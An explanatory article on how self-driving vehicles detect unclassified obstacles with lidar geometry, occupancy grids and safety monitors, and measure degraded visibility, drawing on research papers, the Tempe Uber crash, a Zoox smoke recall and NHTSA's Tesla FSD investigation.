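A vehicle can avoid a ladder without identifying it, as long as its software detects something solid in the lane. Engineers can therefore design the software to sort the space around the vehicle into occupied, free and unobserved, instead of classifying objects. Most methods that do this use lidar, because a ladder reflects laser pulses whether or not anyone has labelled ladders in the training data. These methods can detect objects that a trained detector has learned to ignore.

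Bansal, Kim and colleagues, in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, argue formally for detecting obstacles without classifying them. They describe driving as reaching a destination without entering any region that an obstacle occupies, and show that this condition depends only on the combined area of all the obstacles, regardless of which part belongs to which object or what any object is. They accept that knowing an object's class helps a vehicle predict movement and plan manoeuvres. But their formula takes the position of every obstacle at every future moment as given, and a real vehicle has to predict those positions. This is easy for a ladder lying on the road and much harder for a pedestrian, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed.

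### Separating obstacles from the road

Many of the lidar points on an open road come from the road surface, so the software first has to remove them. Bansal and colleagues analyse an algorithm called Depth Clustering, which works through the points one vertical column at a time. The main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, for example, has 64 lasers stacked about 2.2 metres above the ground, and the lowest beam hits the road nearly 7 metres away. The algorithm assumes that this lowest point is on the road. It then calculates the slope from each point to the next one up, where $\Delta z$ is the difference in height and $\Delta x$ is the horizontal distance:

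$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{|\Delta z|}{|\Delta x|}$$

If the slope changes by more than a threshold, set to 10°, the algorithm marks the point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

Suppose three neighbouring beams would hit an empty road at 20, 20.5 and 21 metres, and a crate stands 20.3 metres ahead. The first beam hits the road. The second hits the crate about 2 cm above the ground, and the slope between these two points is 4°, too small to count as an obstacle. The third hits the crate 5 cm directly above the second, so the slope between them is 90° and the algorithm detects the crate. If the object were a plank only 5 cm high, the third beam would pass over it and hit the road beyond, and the algorithm would treat the plank as road.

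Two lidar points on an obstacle's vertical surface are always enough for the algorithm to detect it. The slope leading up to the first point is some angle $\alpha$ and the slope between the two points is 90°, so at least one of the changes in slope must be 45° or more. Engineers can therefore calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. For Waymo's lidar, this minimum height stays below half a metre out to 75 metres, the limit of its range. Bansal and colleagues call the algorithm verifiable for this reason, and argue that nobody can yet give comparable limits for a neural network.

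Clustering then groups the remaining points that lie close together and draws a box around each group, as Autoware does with its unlabelled clusters. If the permitted gap between points is too large, the algorithm groups a pedestrian with the parked car beside her, and if it is too small, the algorithm splits a lorry into two objects. Either mistake leaves the occupied area much the same, so it may have little effect on emergency braking, but it makes tracking harder.

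### Combining readings in an occupancy grid

One lidar scan can miss a thin object or include a stray return from a raindrop. An occupancy grid combines several scans. It divides the ground around the vehicle into cells and stores, for each cell, the probability $p$ that something occupies it. A cell that no beam has reached starts at 0.5. If a single new reading would by itself imply a probability $r$, the usual update multiplies the odds:

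$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

Suppose one cell contains part of the ladder. A return from inside the cell gives $r = 0.7$. A beam that passes through the cell and hits the road beyond gives $r = 0.4$, which is weaker evidence because the beam may have slipped between two rungs. With these invented values, three readings change the cell as follows:

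| Reading | $r$ | Odds of being occupied | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Return from the cell | 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Beam passes through | 0.4 | 1.56 | 0.61 |
| Return from the cell | 0.7 | 3.63 | 0.78 |

The miss in the second reading lowers the probability of occupancy but doesn't remove all evidence of the ladder. A planner that treats anything above 0.65 as occupied would briefly stop detecting the ladder, then detect it again.

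The single number can't always distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. If a passing beam counted as strongly as a return, one of each would bring the cell back to 0.5, the value of a cell that no beam has reached. A designer who wants the planner to treat these cases differently has to store more information, such as the number of readings.

The update also assumes that the readings are independent and that the cell's contents do not move. Spray behind a lorry can violate the first assumption by producing the same false return scan after scan, and a parked car violates the second when it drives off. If the car had produced 20 returns, 42 beams would have to pass through the example cell before its probability fell back to 0.5, and until then the grid would show a phantom obstacle. Designers can limit how close the probability gets to 1, or use a dynamic grid that also estimates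 how the contents of each cell are moving.

### A braking override with a guarantee

A geometric algorithm can check a neural network as well as replace it. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) runs Depth Clustering beside a complete driving system, which keeps control as long as the two agree. For each obstacle that Depth Clustering finds in the lidar data, a small safety program checks whether the main system's object list covers it at roughly the right distance. The program accepts a listed distance that is too short, because this only makes the vehicle brake early, but allows little error if the distance is too long. If nothing on the list covers the obstacle, the program calculates whether the obstacle could reach the vehicle's path before the vehicle can stop, and brakes if it could.

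The comparison does not use labels, so if the network labels a ladder as a barrier, the detection still passes the check as long as the box is in the right place.

The guarantee takes the form of a speed limit. Let $a$ be the vehicle's maximum safe deceleration, $L$ the delay before it brakes, and $D$ the distance at which the lidar algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of some chosen minimum height, less a safety margin. The vehicle travels $vL$ before braking and $v^2/2a$ while braking. Setting the sum equal to $D$ and solving for the speed gives

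$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

Below this speed, the vehicle always stops before hitting a stationary obstacle that the main system has missed. In their simulations, Bansal and colleagues used a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and, as the obstacle, the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The limit came to 17.7 m/s, or about 40 mph. This speed implies a $D$ of only 21 metres, even though the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. Its 32 lasers leave wide gaps between the beams, so it can guarantee detection of a low obstacle only at close range.

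The assumed delay is short. The researchers measured up to 38 milliseconds for the lidar algorithm and up to another 10 for the safety program, excluding time spent waiting for sensor data. A delay of 48 milliseconds would lower the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s, but a half-second delay between the laser pulse and full braking would lower it to 14.4 m/s, or 32 mph.

The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, not a car crossing the road. It assumes that every beam that hits something solid within range returns a measurable signal. An obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which means about 17 cm at 75 metres for Waymo's lidar, and somebody, presumably a regulator, has to set the minimum height. The proof covers ground removal but not the later steps that filter out noise and draw boxes, so a filter in the running system could discard an obstacle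 that the algorithm is proven to find.

The researchers tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the algorithm's detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. This is encouraging, although they were judging the doubtful cases in a test they had designed. It is also weak evidence that the algorithm would detect a flat ladder, which is far lower than the half-metre objects it is certain to detect at 75 metres.

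The simulations used Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A car started at between 5 and 40 m/s with another vehicle in its path, 10 to 100 metres ahead, and the researchers deleted that vehicle from the neural network's output. They compared the safety program with an ideal case in which the car braked from the start. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were identical. Above it, the safety program had more collisions than the ideal case. Some runs still ended in a safe stop, partly because false detections had made the car brake early.

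False detections would be a bigger problem on a public road. Bansal and colleagues examined their effect in one scenario, where a car starting at 1 m/s passed an obstacle in the next lane and braked slightly more than it would have without them. They don't report how often the system brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, which would determine whether it is usable.

### Checking an object list against the grid

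*Safe Perception* (2022), by Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues at Intel Labs, describes a hierarchical monitor and treats false alarms as a central concern. The monitor compares the main detector's object list with an occupancy grid built from lidar points. Each listed object should correspond to occupied cells, and vice versa. Where the list and grid conflict, the monitor outputs a corrected list, so the planner can steer around a missed obstacle instead of only braking for it.

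The monitor estimates the height of the road, then gives each lidar point an obstacle score from 0 to 1. Points on the road score 0, as do points high enough for the vehicle to pass beneath. Points clearly between the two score 1. For low points, which could belong to a kerb, a slope or a piece of debris, the score depends on how steeply the surface rises.

Two neural networks then help assess the doubtful points. One estimates from lidar whether an object occupies each part of the grid, while the other classifies the pixels of the camera image. The monitor keeps any point whose geometric score exceeds 0.9, whatever the networks output, so it still detects an obstacle that is obvious from its shape when the networks' training data has a gap. It keeps a point between 0.5 and 0.9 only if the networks give it enough support. It discards every point that scores 0.5 or less, even if both networks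 flag it, so it misses a ladder that is too flat to score higher.

Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor on driving data from Lyft, counting only objects on the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The main detector was PointPillars, the same type of lidar network that did badly on construction vehicles in nuScenes. Its confidence threshold sets how sure it must be before it reports an object:

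| System | Objects missed (of 3,046) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry alone, sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| Geometry alone, normal setting | 15 | 41 |
| Complete monitor | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars, threshold 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| PointPillars, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars at 0.1 with monitor | 4 | 179 |
| PointPillars at 0.5 with monitor | 4 | 62 |

Lowering PointPillars' threshold recovered most of the missed objects but produced 25 times as many false alarms. Keeping the higher threshold and adding the monitor recovered more of the missed objects, with far fewer false alarms. The four remaining misses were all vehicles largely hidden behind another vehicle that the monitor had detected. At a threshold of 0.3, PointPillars also missed a cyclist in plain view.

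These numbers probably overstate how well both systems perform. Buerkle and colleagues trained PointPillars and the monitor's lidar network on most of the frames from each recorded drive and tested them on the remaining 5% or so. Many test scenes would therefore have closely resembled training scenes. They also counted an object as found if any occupied cell touched its label. More importantly for unknown objects, the test could count misses only among labelled objects. If the monitor had detected an unlabelled ladder in the road, the test would have counted that as a false alarm.

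This monitor and Perception Simplex rely mainly on geometric checks, so they can catch objects missing from the detector's training data. The two networks in Aslam and colleagues' monitor might both miss such objects. But the geometric checks may depend on the same lidar as the detector, and if the lidar receives no return from an object, both the detector and the check may miss it.

### The Tempe crash and lost motion history

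The 2018 crash in Tempe shows that detecting an obstacle is not enough. Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. At 44 mph, the car could have stopped in about 65 metres with moderate braking of 3 m/s². The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
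| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the next lane and static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its label, such as continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Each change of label deleted the object's past positions, so at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact the software had only a few tenths of a second of history for the pedestrian. As a result, it predicted that she would move along the lane, when she was walking across it.

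According to the NTSB report, the software could classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian but would not assign that person a goal. This differs slightly from IEEE Spectrum's account, in which the software could not make that classification. The software might still have predicted from the woman's velocity that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

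At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around what it treated as a static object. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer steer around her, and the car needed to brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase its braking faster than the system normally allowed. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency while it checked the hazard, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause violent braking. The car did not alert the human operator when this delay began. When the second ended, the software calculated that its maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

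If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s² when it was 1.2 seconds from impact, it would have hit at roughly 18 mph, based on a simple calculation from the recorded speeds. But Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase would have ruled this out. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

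Perception Simplex might not have helped in the Tempe crash, although Bansal and colleagues include it in their survey of crashes that motivate the design. Uber's software tracked the pedestrian until the impact. If her position was on its object list under any label, the safety program would have treated the lidar obstacle as already detected and left the main system in control, as it is designed to do even if the main system's plan leads to a collision.

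Keeping the motion history would have addressed the problem more directly. Suppose a tracker records a person 6 metres to the side of the car's lane and, half a second later, 5.25 metres from it. The person is moving sideways at 1.5 m/s and, at that speed, will enter the lane in another 3.5 seconds. The tracker can calculate this from the two positions without a label. If it deletes the first position when the label changes from "vehicle" to "unknown", it can't calculate a speed and may predict that the person will stay put. A change of label means that the classifier was wrong at least once, but the earlier position measurements are still as accurate as before.

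If the tracker confuses two objects, keeping the history assigns the old object's movement to the new one. A sudden change of label may be a sign of this mistake. The tracker can check whether the new detection's position and size match its prediction, rather than discard the history whenever a label changes.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to use all of an object's earlier positions even if its label changed, and to include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It also removed the one-second suppression period and allowed the car to brake hard to soften an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the better tracking, because the new software also classified her correctly at 88 metres.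 Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression period, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Harmfulness in place of a class

Another proposal keeps the neural network but changes what it predicts. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, trained a network to draw a three-dimensional box around each object and label it "harmful" or "harmless". Its inputs are a front camera image, lidar points, and the vehicle's speed and steering angle.

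The researchers assigned the training labels with a danger zone about as wide as a lane, which starts at the vehicle and turns with the steering angle. Its length in metres is

$$\text{length} = 2v + \text{minimum safe distance}$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. The network therefore estimates an object's position, size and orientation, and whether it is in the way. It does not estimate mass or hardness. One of the paper's motivating examples is a heavy piece of metal that a vehicle mistakes for rubbish, but a cardboard box of the same size and in the same place would get the same label.

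The network was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 11 kinds of object absent from its training data, including a barrel, a hay bale and a shopping bag. For harmful objects, its average precision was 74.0 on known kinds and 71.4 on unknown ones. Those figures leave out boxes that matched no real object. Counting all such boxes as mistakes about unknown objects lowered the score on unknown kinds from 71.4 to 65.2 for harmful objects and from 72.5 to 34.5 for harmless ones. The larger drop for harmless objects shows that most of the stray boxes labelled parts of the background as harmless, which should seldom cause braking.

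The small gap between known and unknown objects suggests that a detector can learn to draw boxes around unfamiliar things if its training data includes a range of roadside objects and doesn't require it to tell them apart. The harm label is less useful, because once the network has drawn a box, an ordinary program could calculate exactly whether the box overlaps the danger zone. This would avoid the errors that learning introduces, the most common of which was labeling an object harmful a frame or two early.

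The zone is also too simple for fast traffic, because its length grows in proportion to speed while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 65 mph the zone extends 58 metres plus the minimum distance, but a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² needs 84 metres to stop. The rule also ignores the movement of other objects, so the pedestrian in Tempe would probably have counted as harmless until she began to enter the car's lane, about 1.5 seconds before the impact. Taha and colleagues present the rule as a proof of concept and plan to develop better rules.

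### Where geometry fails

Lidar geometry works best on nearby objects that stand up from the road. A ladder lying flat has little height, and the gaps between beams widen with distance. The truck in Aurora's video detected a ladder at more than 150 metres, more than twice the 75-metre range of the main lidar in Waymo's dataset. With that lidar, a truck at 65 mph would have at most 75 metres to react to any object, and less for a low one.

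Smoke, fog and rain shorten the range further. Bansal and colleagues use a rule of thumb that haze weakens a laser beam ten times as fast as clear air does, and fog a hundred times as fast. The usable range shrinks by the same factors, from 75 metres to 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in dense fog. Their formula would then limit the vehicle to about 24 mph in haze, if the object is tall enough to detect at that distance. In dense fog, the beams would not reach the road, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

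The same particles can also reflect the beam early and cause the system to detect an obstacle that isn't there. Buerkle and colleagues found this with spray behind a car on a wet road. Their monitor also raised false alarms for overhanging branches, and for plants at the edge of the road because the map was not accurate enough to separate them from the road. A branch may be worth avoiding, since it could damage the sensors, but stopping for every roadside plant would make the vehicle impractical.

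Water can cause the opposite error. A still surface may reflect the beam away from the vehicle like a mirror, so no signal returns. The software should treat those cells as unobserved, because marking them free could lead the vehicle to drive into the water. Muddy water may return a signal from its surface, which is as flat as a good road. Ground removal would classify that surface as road whether the water is 5 centimetres or a metre deep.

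Even when the geometric method correctly detects a plastic bag, it can lead to the wrong action. The bag occupies space, and its lidar points may look much like those of a rock. Braking hard for the bag on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, while driving over the rock could wreck the vehicle. To tell them apart, the software needs evidence of what the object is made of, such as its appearance or the way it moves in the wind. Classification therefore remains useful even in a system that can detect obstacles without it. Autoware's message format has an OVER_DRIVABLE label for this purpose, but the software can apply it only to a bag it has recognised as harmless.

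## Measuring visibility and operating conditions across the scene

Fog can hide an obstacle from both a neural network and the lidar check that backs it up. The vehicle then can't flag the obstacle, but it can still measure the fog. A condition-based scene score uses such measurements to estimate how well the vehicle can perceive its surroundings. Because the score doesn't depend on detecting objects, it can provide a warning even when the sensors have missed one. It can't help with an unfamiliar object in normal conditions, such as a ladder on a dry road at noon.

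### Conditions a vehicle can measure

*SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind from Stadtpilot, a project to automate driving on the inner ring road of Braunschweig, Germany. The system used data such as rainfall, temperature, tyre speed and the car's sideways slip to decide when the car should drive more cautiously or carry out a safety manoeuvre.

Other components of a scene score measure how clear the sensors' view is. Mud on a camera lens leaves a patch that stays the same while the rest of the image changes, so software can estimate how much of the view is blocked. Glare produces large areas of pixels at maximum brightness, and darkness produces dim, noisy images.

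Visibility is harder to estimate because it depends on distance. In uniform fog or smoke, the contrast $C$ between an object and its background falls exponentially with the distance $d$:

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast close up and $\beta$ increases with the density of the fog. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about $3/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre, visibility is 100 metres, but a detector that needs 20% of the original contrast would stop working at 54 metres. A weather station's visibility figure can therefore overstate how far the vehicle can detect objects.

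Disagreement between sensors can also reveal poor conditions. Radar works better in fog than a camera does, so if radar still tracks a car that the camera no longer detects, the camera's view has probably deteriorated. Agreement is weaker evidence of good conditions, since dense smoke can blind both a camera and a lidar.

A vehicle can also measure how close it is to the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). Suppose the ODD requires 150 metres of visibility, and a score rises linearly from 0 at that limit to 1 at 300 metres. At 180 metres the score is 0.2. The rate of change also matters, because if visibility is falling by 10 metres per second, the vehicle will leave its ODD in three seconds.

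Peng and colleagues object that measurements like Stadtpilot's don't capture the driving software's limitations. Their method combines the risk of collision with the detector's uncertainty, and other methods use a driving model's internal features. Engineers can also keep measuring observable conditions and learn from data which ones make a particular detector fail.

### A monitor built from fuzzy rules

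Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, train a monitor that uses the conditions to predict when an object detector will miss something. They use the public detector yolov5x6 and the 10,000 evaluation images of BDD100K, a driving dataset. Each image has labels for weather, road type and time of day. They add numerical values for the image's brightness, clearness and contrast, and record whether it is blurry or low in contrast.

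Removing images with undefined labels leaves 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. The detector runs on each image, which gets a 1 if the detector misses an object and a 0 if it doesn't.

The monitor learns from one training image at a time. It first predicts whether the detector missed anything, then uses the result to update a running measure of its own accuracy. Next, it compares the image's conditions with the groups it has already formed, called dataclouds. If the conditions fit a group, it updates that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. It also merges or removes groups as training continues.

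Each group has a prototype $p_k$, the average of its members' conditions. Membership is fuzzy, which means that an image can belong to several groups to different degrees. For an image with conditions $o$, membership of group $k$ is

$$\mu_k(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p_k \rVert^2 / \sigma_k^2}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the average squared distance of the group's members from the prototype. Membership is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of $\sigma_k$. Each group also has a rule: if the conditions resemble prototype $k$, then the prediction is

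$$\varphi_k = a_0 + a_1 o_1 + \dots + a_j o_j$$

where the monitor learns the coefficients $a$ during training. A value near 1 predicts a miss.

One published prototype is a city street on a clear night, with a brightness of 18.2, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12. Suppose a new image has the same labels but values of 24, 2.5 and 0.2. The squared distance is 5.8² + 0.32² + 0.08², or about 33.7. If $\sigma_k^2$ is 100, the image's membership is 1/(1 + 0.337), or 0.75. With invented coefficients, the rule might give

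$$\varphi = 1.1 - 0.01 \times 24 - 0.05 \times 2.5 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.635$$

Fuzzy systems of this type usually average the rules' outputs, weighted by membership. If the image also has a membership of 0.15 in a daytime group whose rule gives 0.1, the result is (0.75 × 0.635 + 0.15 × 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor would raise an alarm. Brightness accounts for nearly all of the distance in this example because its values are much larger than those for contrast and clearness. Engineers would have to rescale the measurements for the other two to matter.

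Training produced ten groups. Two of them, the dark city street and the overcast city street by day, predicted misses. Salvi and colleagues turned the groups into a readable ODD that allows clear, snowy, overcast or partly cloudy weather on city streets and highways at any time of day, but excludes the two unreliable groups.

An engineer can look at an example image from each group and see what the monitor has learned to exclude, which is much harder with a neural network. But each exclusion lists exact values, such as a brightness of 111.2, a contrast of 3.284 and a clearness of 0.48, so it needs a tolerance to cover other images. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one example image may not represent its whole group well. The paper also gives the same three values for the dark street and for an image labelled as a highway in daytime, so one of those descriptions is probably wrong.

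### How many misses the fuzzy monitor caught

Salvi and colleagues compared their monitor with other classifiers trained on the same conditions, and with random alarms. They tested each one on all missed objects and on hazardous misses, which they defined as failures to detect a stopped car directly ahead. The table converts their published rates into the share of misses caught. A needless alarm is one raised when the detector had made no error of the kind being tested, as a share of all images:

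| Monitor | All misses caught | Needless alarms | Hazardous misses caught | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 23.6% | 40% | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 20.8% | 38% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 20.6% | 23% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 7% | 5.0% | 85% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 1.4% | 0% | 3.2% |

These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract of a greater increase in safety than other monitors achieved. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. The neural network caught most of them, but only by raising alarms on the great majority of images. The published rates imply only about a dozen hazardous misses in total, so the percentages based on them are rough.

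Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the ODD, which had already excluded the worst conditions and left the monitor little to improve. That explanation is unconvincing for misses in general, because the detector still missed something in more than 40% of the images. The fuzzy monitor raised few needless alarms mainly because it raised few alarms of any kind. Its alarms were right about 55% of the time, only moderately better than picking images at random.

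Weather and light may be too coarse to predict which objects a vehicle will miss. They affect every object in an image, but a miss can also depend on how small an object is or what is in front of it.

### From rules to an assurance case

The groups can also serve as evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects test results to a claim that a system is safe enough. Salvi and colleagues build one for the hazard of a stopped car ahead.

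For each of the eight reliable groups, they multiply the share of images in the group by the detector's rate of hazardous misses there. The results add up to 0.232. They assume that the vehicle travels at 40 km/h, processes ten images per second and meets a stopped car every 500 metres. It covers 1.11 metres per image, so the chance of meeting a stopped car is about 0.0022 per image. Finally, they assume that every miss causes a crash:

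$$0.232 \times 0.0022 \times 1 = 5.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

That would be a crash every 2.2 kilometres. The researchers leave it to a safety expert to set an acceptable limit, so the example shows how the argument is structured, but not that the detector is safe.

The assumption about crashes is also extremely cautious. In the scenario, the vehicle's tracker loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows after five more. If the misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be 0.232¹⁴, or about one in a billion. They are not independent, because images taken a tenth of a second apart share the same darkness or fog. The real risk lies somewhere between the cautious assumption and this estimate, and the monitor's rules do not show where.

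Engineers can still use the breakdown by group as a guide. If one group contains 10% of the images and has a 60% miss rate, it contributes 0.06 to the total. Engineers could exclude those conditions from the ODD or collect more training data for them, then recalculate the risk.

### Combining several measurements into one score

A designer can also combine measurements with a fixed formula. In *A Modular, Real-Time Framework for Interpretable Scene-Level Reliability in Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Huang, Liang and colleagues propose a score that software can break down into its likely causes. Knowing the cause of a low score helps the vehicle choose a response, since it can wash a dirty lens but can only slow down or stop for fog. Their student project, SceneClarity, combines the output of perception with signals about the environment, and keeps the score's components separate so that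 engineers can replace one without redesigning the rest. The project illustrates a useful design but does not show that the score predicts failures.

The formula can also determine whether the score falls at all. These invented components run from 0 for useless to 1 for ideal:

| Component | Light rain | Dense smoke at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Unblocked sensors | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Visibility along the road | 0.80 | 0.05 |
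| Lighting | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Absence of rain | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Agreement between sensors | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| **Minimum** | **0.80** | **0.05** |
| **Product** | **0.33** | **0.05** |

The average is the same for a wet road and for a road that the vehicle can't perceive. Giving visibility more weight only partly solves this. When visibility fails completely and every other component is perfect, the average falls below 0.5 only if visibility has more than half of the total weight. Only one component can have that much weight, so no set of weights can bring the average below 0.5 whichever component fails.

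The minimum reveals the smoke immediately, but a false alarm in any component also causes a false alarm in the minimum. If each of five components wrongly drops below the threshold in 1% of images, independently of the others, the minimum wrongly drops below it in 4.9%. The minimum also gives the same score to a scene with one component at 0.4 and a scene with all five at 0.4.

The product reflects several problems at once, but it also depends on how many components the designer includes. Ten components at 0.95 multiply to only 0.60, even though a value of 0.95 indicates nearly ideal conditions.

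A low component may also be irrelevant to the current manoeuvre. A blocked rear camera matters more for changing lanes than for driving straight ahead. Designers could therefore calculate a separate minimum for each manoeuvre, using only the sensors it requires.

### The Zoox smoke recall

On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into heavy smoke at an active fire scene. Zoox reported the incident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the smoke obscured the scene and nobody had yet put out cones. The vehicle entered, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote Zoox employee. First responders then placed cones across two of the three through lanes. Nobody was injured.

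The recall report doesn't name the city, but The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las Vegas. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (Barmann, 2026) includes a correction from Zoox that its remote guidance is not remote control of the vehicle.

Zoox decided on July 7 to recall the software, which it had installed on 105 robotaxis since April 23. It said the software might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. As a temporary measure, it strengthened its procedures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, and it released new software on July 15. Zoox said its review had found no other similar event. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the recall came as NHTSA was also pressing robotaxi companies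 about vehicles entering emergency scenes.

Zoox described the update as an improvement to its vehicles' existing smoke detection, which was inadequate on June 20. The report's cause field is blank, so it is unclear whether the software detected the smoke too late, mistook it for something else or gave it too little weight. The hard braking after entry is consistent with late detection, but something inside the smoke could also have triggered it.

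A useful visibility score must measure how far along the planned path the vehicle can confirm that the road is clear. Measuring visibility only at the vehicle is not enough, because a robotaxi approaching a cloud of smoke may still be in clean air, with dry lenses and good light. An average over the whole image could also stay high if the smoke covers only the road ahead.

The score would have to fall before the vehicle came within its stopping distance of the smoke. The recall report gives no speed. With a half-second delay and moderate braking of 3 m/s², a vehicle needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and 62 metres from 40 mph. If the software can first distinguish the smoke at 100 metres, a vehicle at 40 mph has 38 metres, or just over two seconds, to confirm the problem before it must brake. Averaging the score over several seconds to remove noise could use up that time.

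The software would also have to distinguish heavy smoke from a puff of exhaust or steam. If the score were too sensitive, the vehicle would stop for both, but a filter that removes small plumes might also remove the edge of a large one. Radar could detect a fire engine inside the smoke, but a lane with no radar detections could still contain hoses or people.

### Tesla's system for detecting degraded cameras

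Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras and needs a human to supervise it and take over when it can't handle a situation. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this software recognises poor visibility and warns the driver early enough to respond.

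NHTSA opened an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency had begun a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It has since identified nine, one of them fatal, and is examining six more incidents. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, NHTSA must complete this stage before it can pursue a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, from October 2026, still describes the investigation as an engineering analysis, so the alleged defect remains unproven.

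In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

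Tesla began developing an update to the system on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

FSD uses the same cameras for driving and for detecting poor visibility. Some self-monitoring is still possible, since glare leaves saturated pixels that software can measure. But if dust hides a car and the software doesn't recognise the dust, its object list may look the same as it would for an empty road, and FSD has no radar data to check the list against.

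NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. The request excludes conditions the vehicle can clear itself, such as ordinary rain that the wipers can handle. It also seeks more material about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

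These distances and delays determine whether a warning is useful. At 65 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop. If fog reduces the cameras' detection range to 60 metres, a driver alerted to a stopped car at that distance would have to brake instantly to avoid hitting it. The system therefore has to warn the driver as visibility declines, before its detection range falls below the stopping distance.

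In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, which could make an inattentive driver more likely to miss the alert. NHTSA also asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers.

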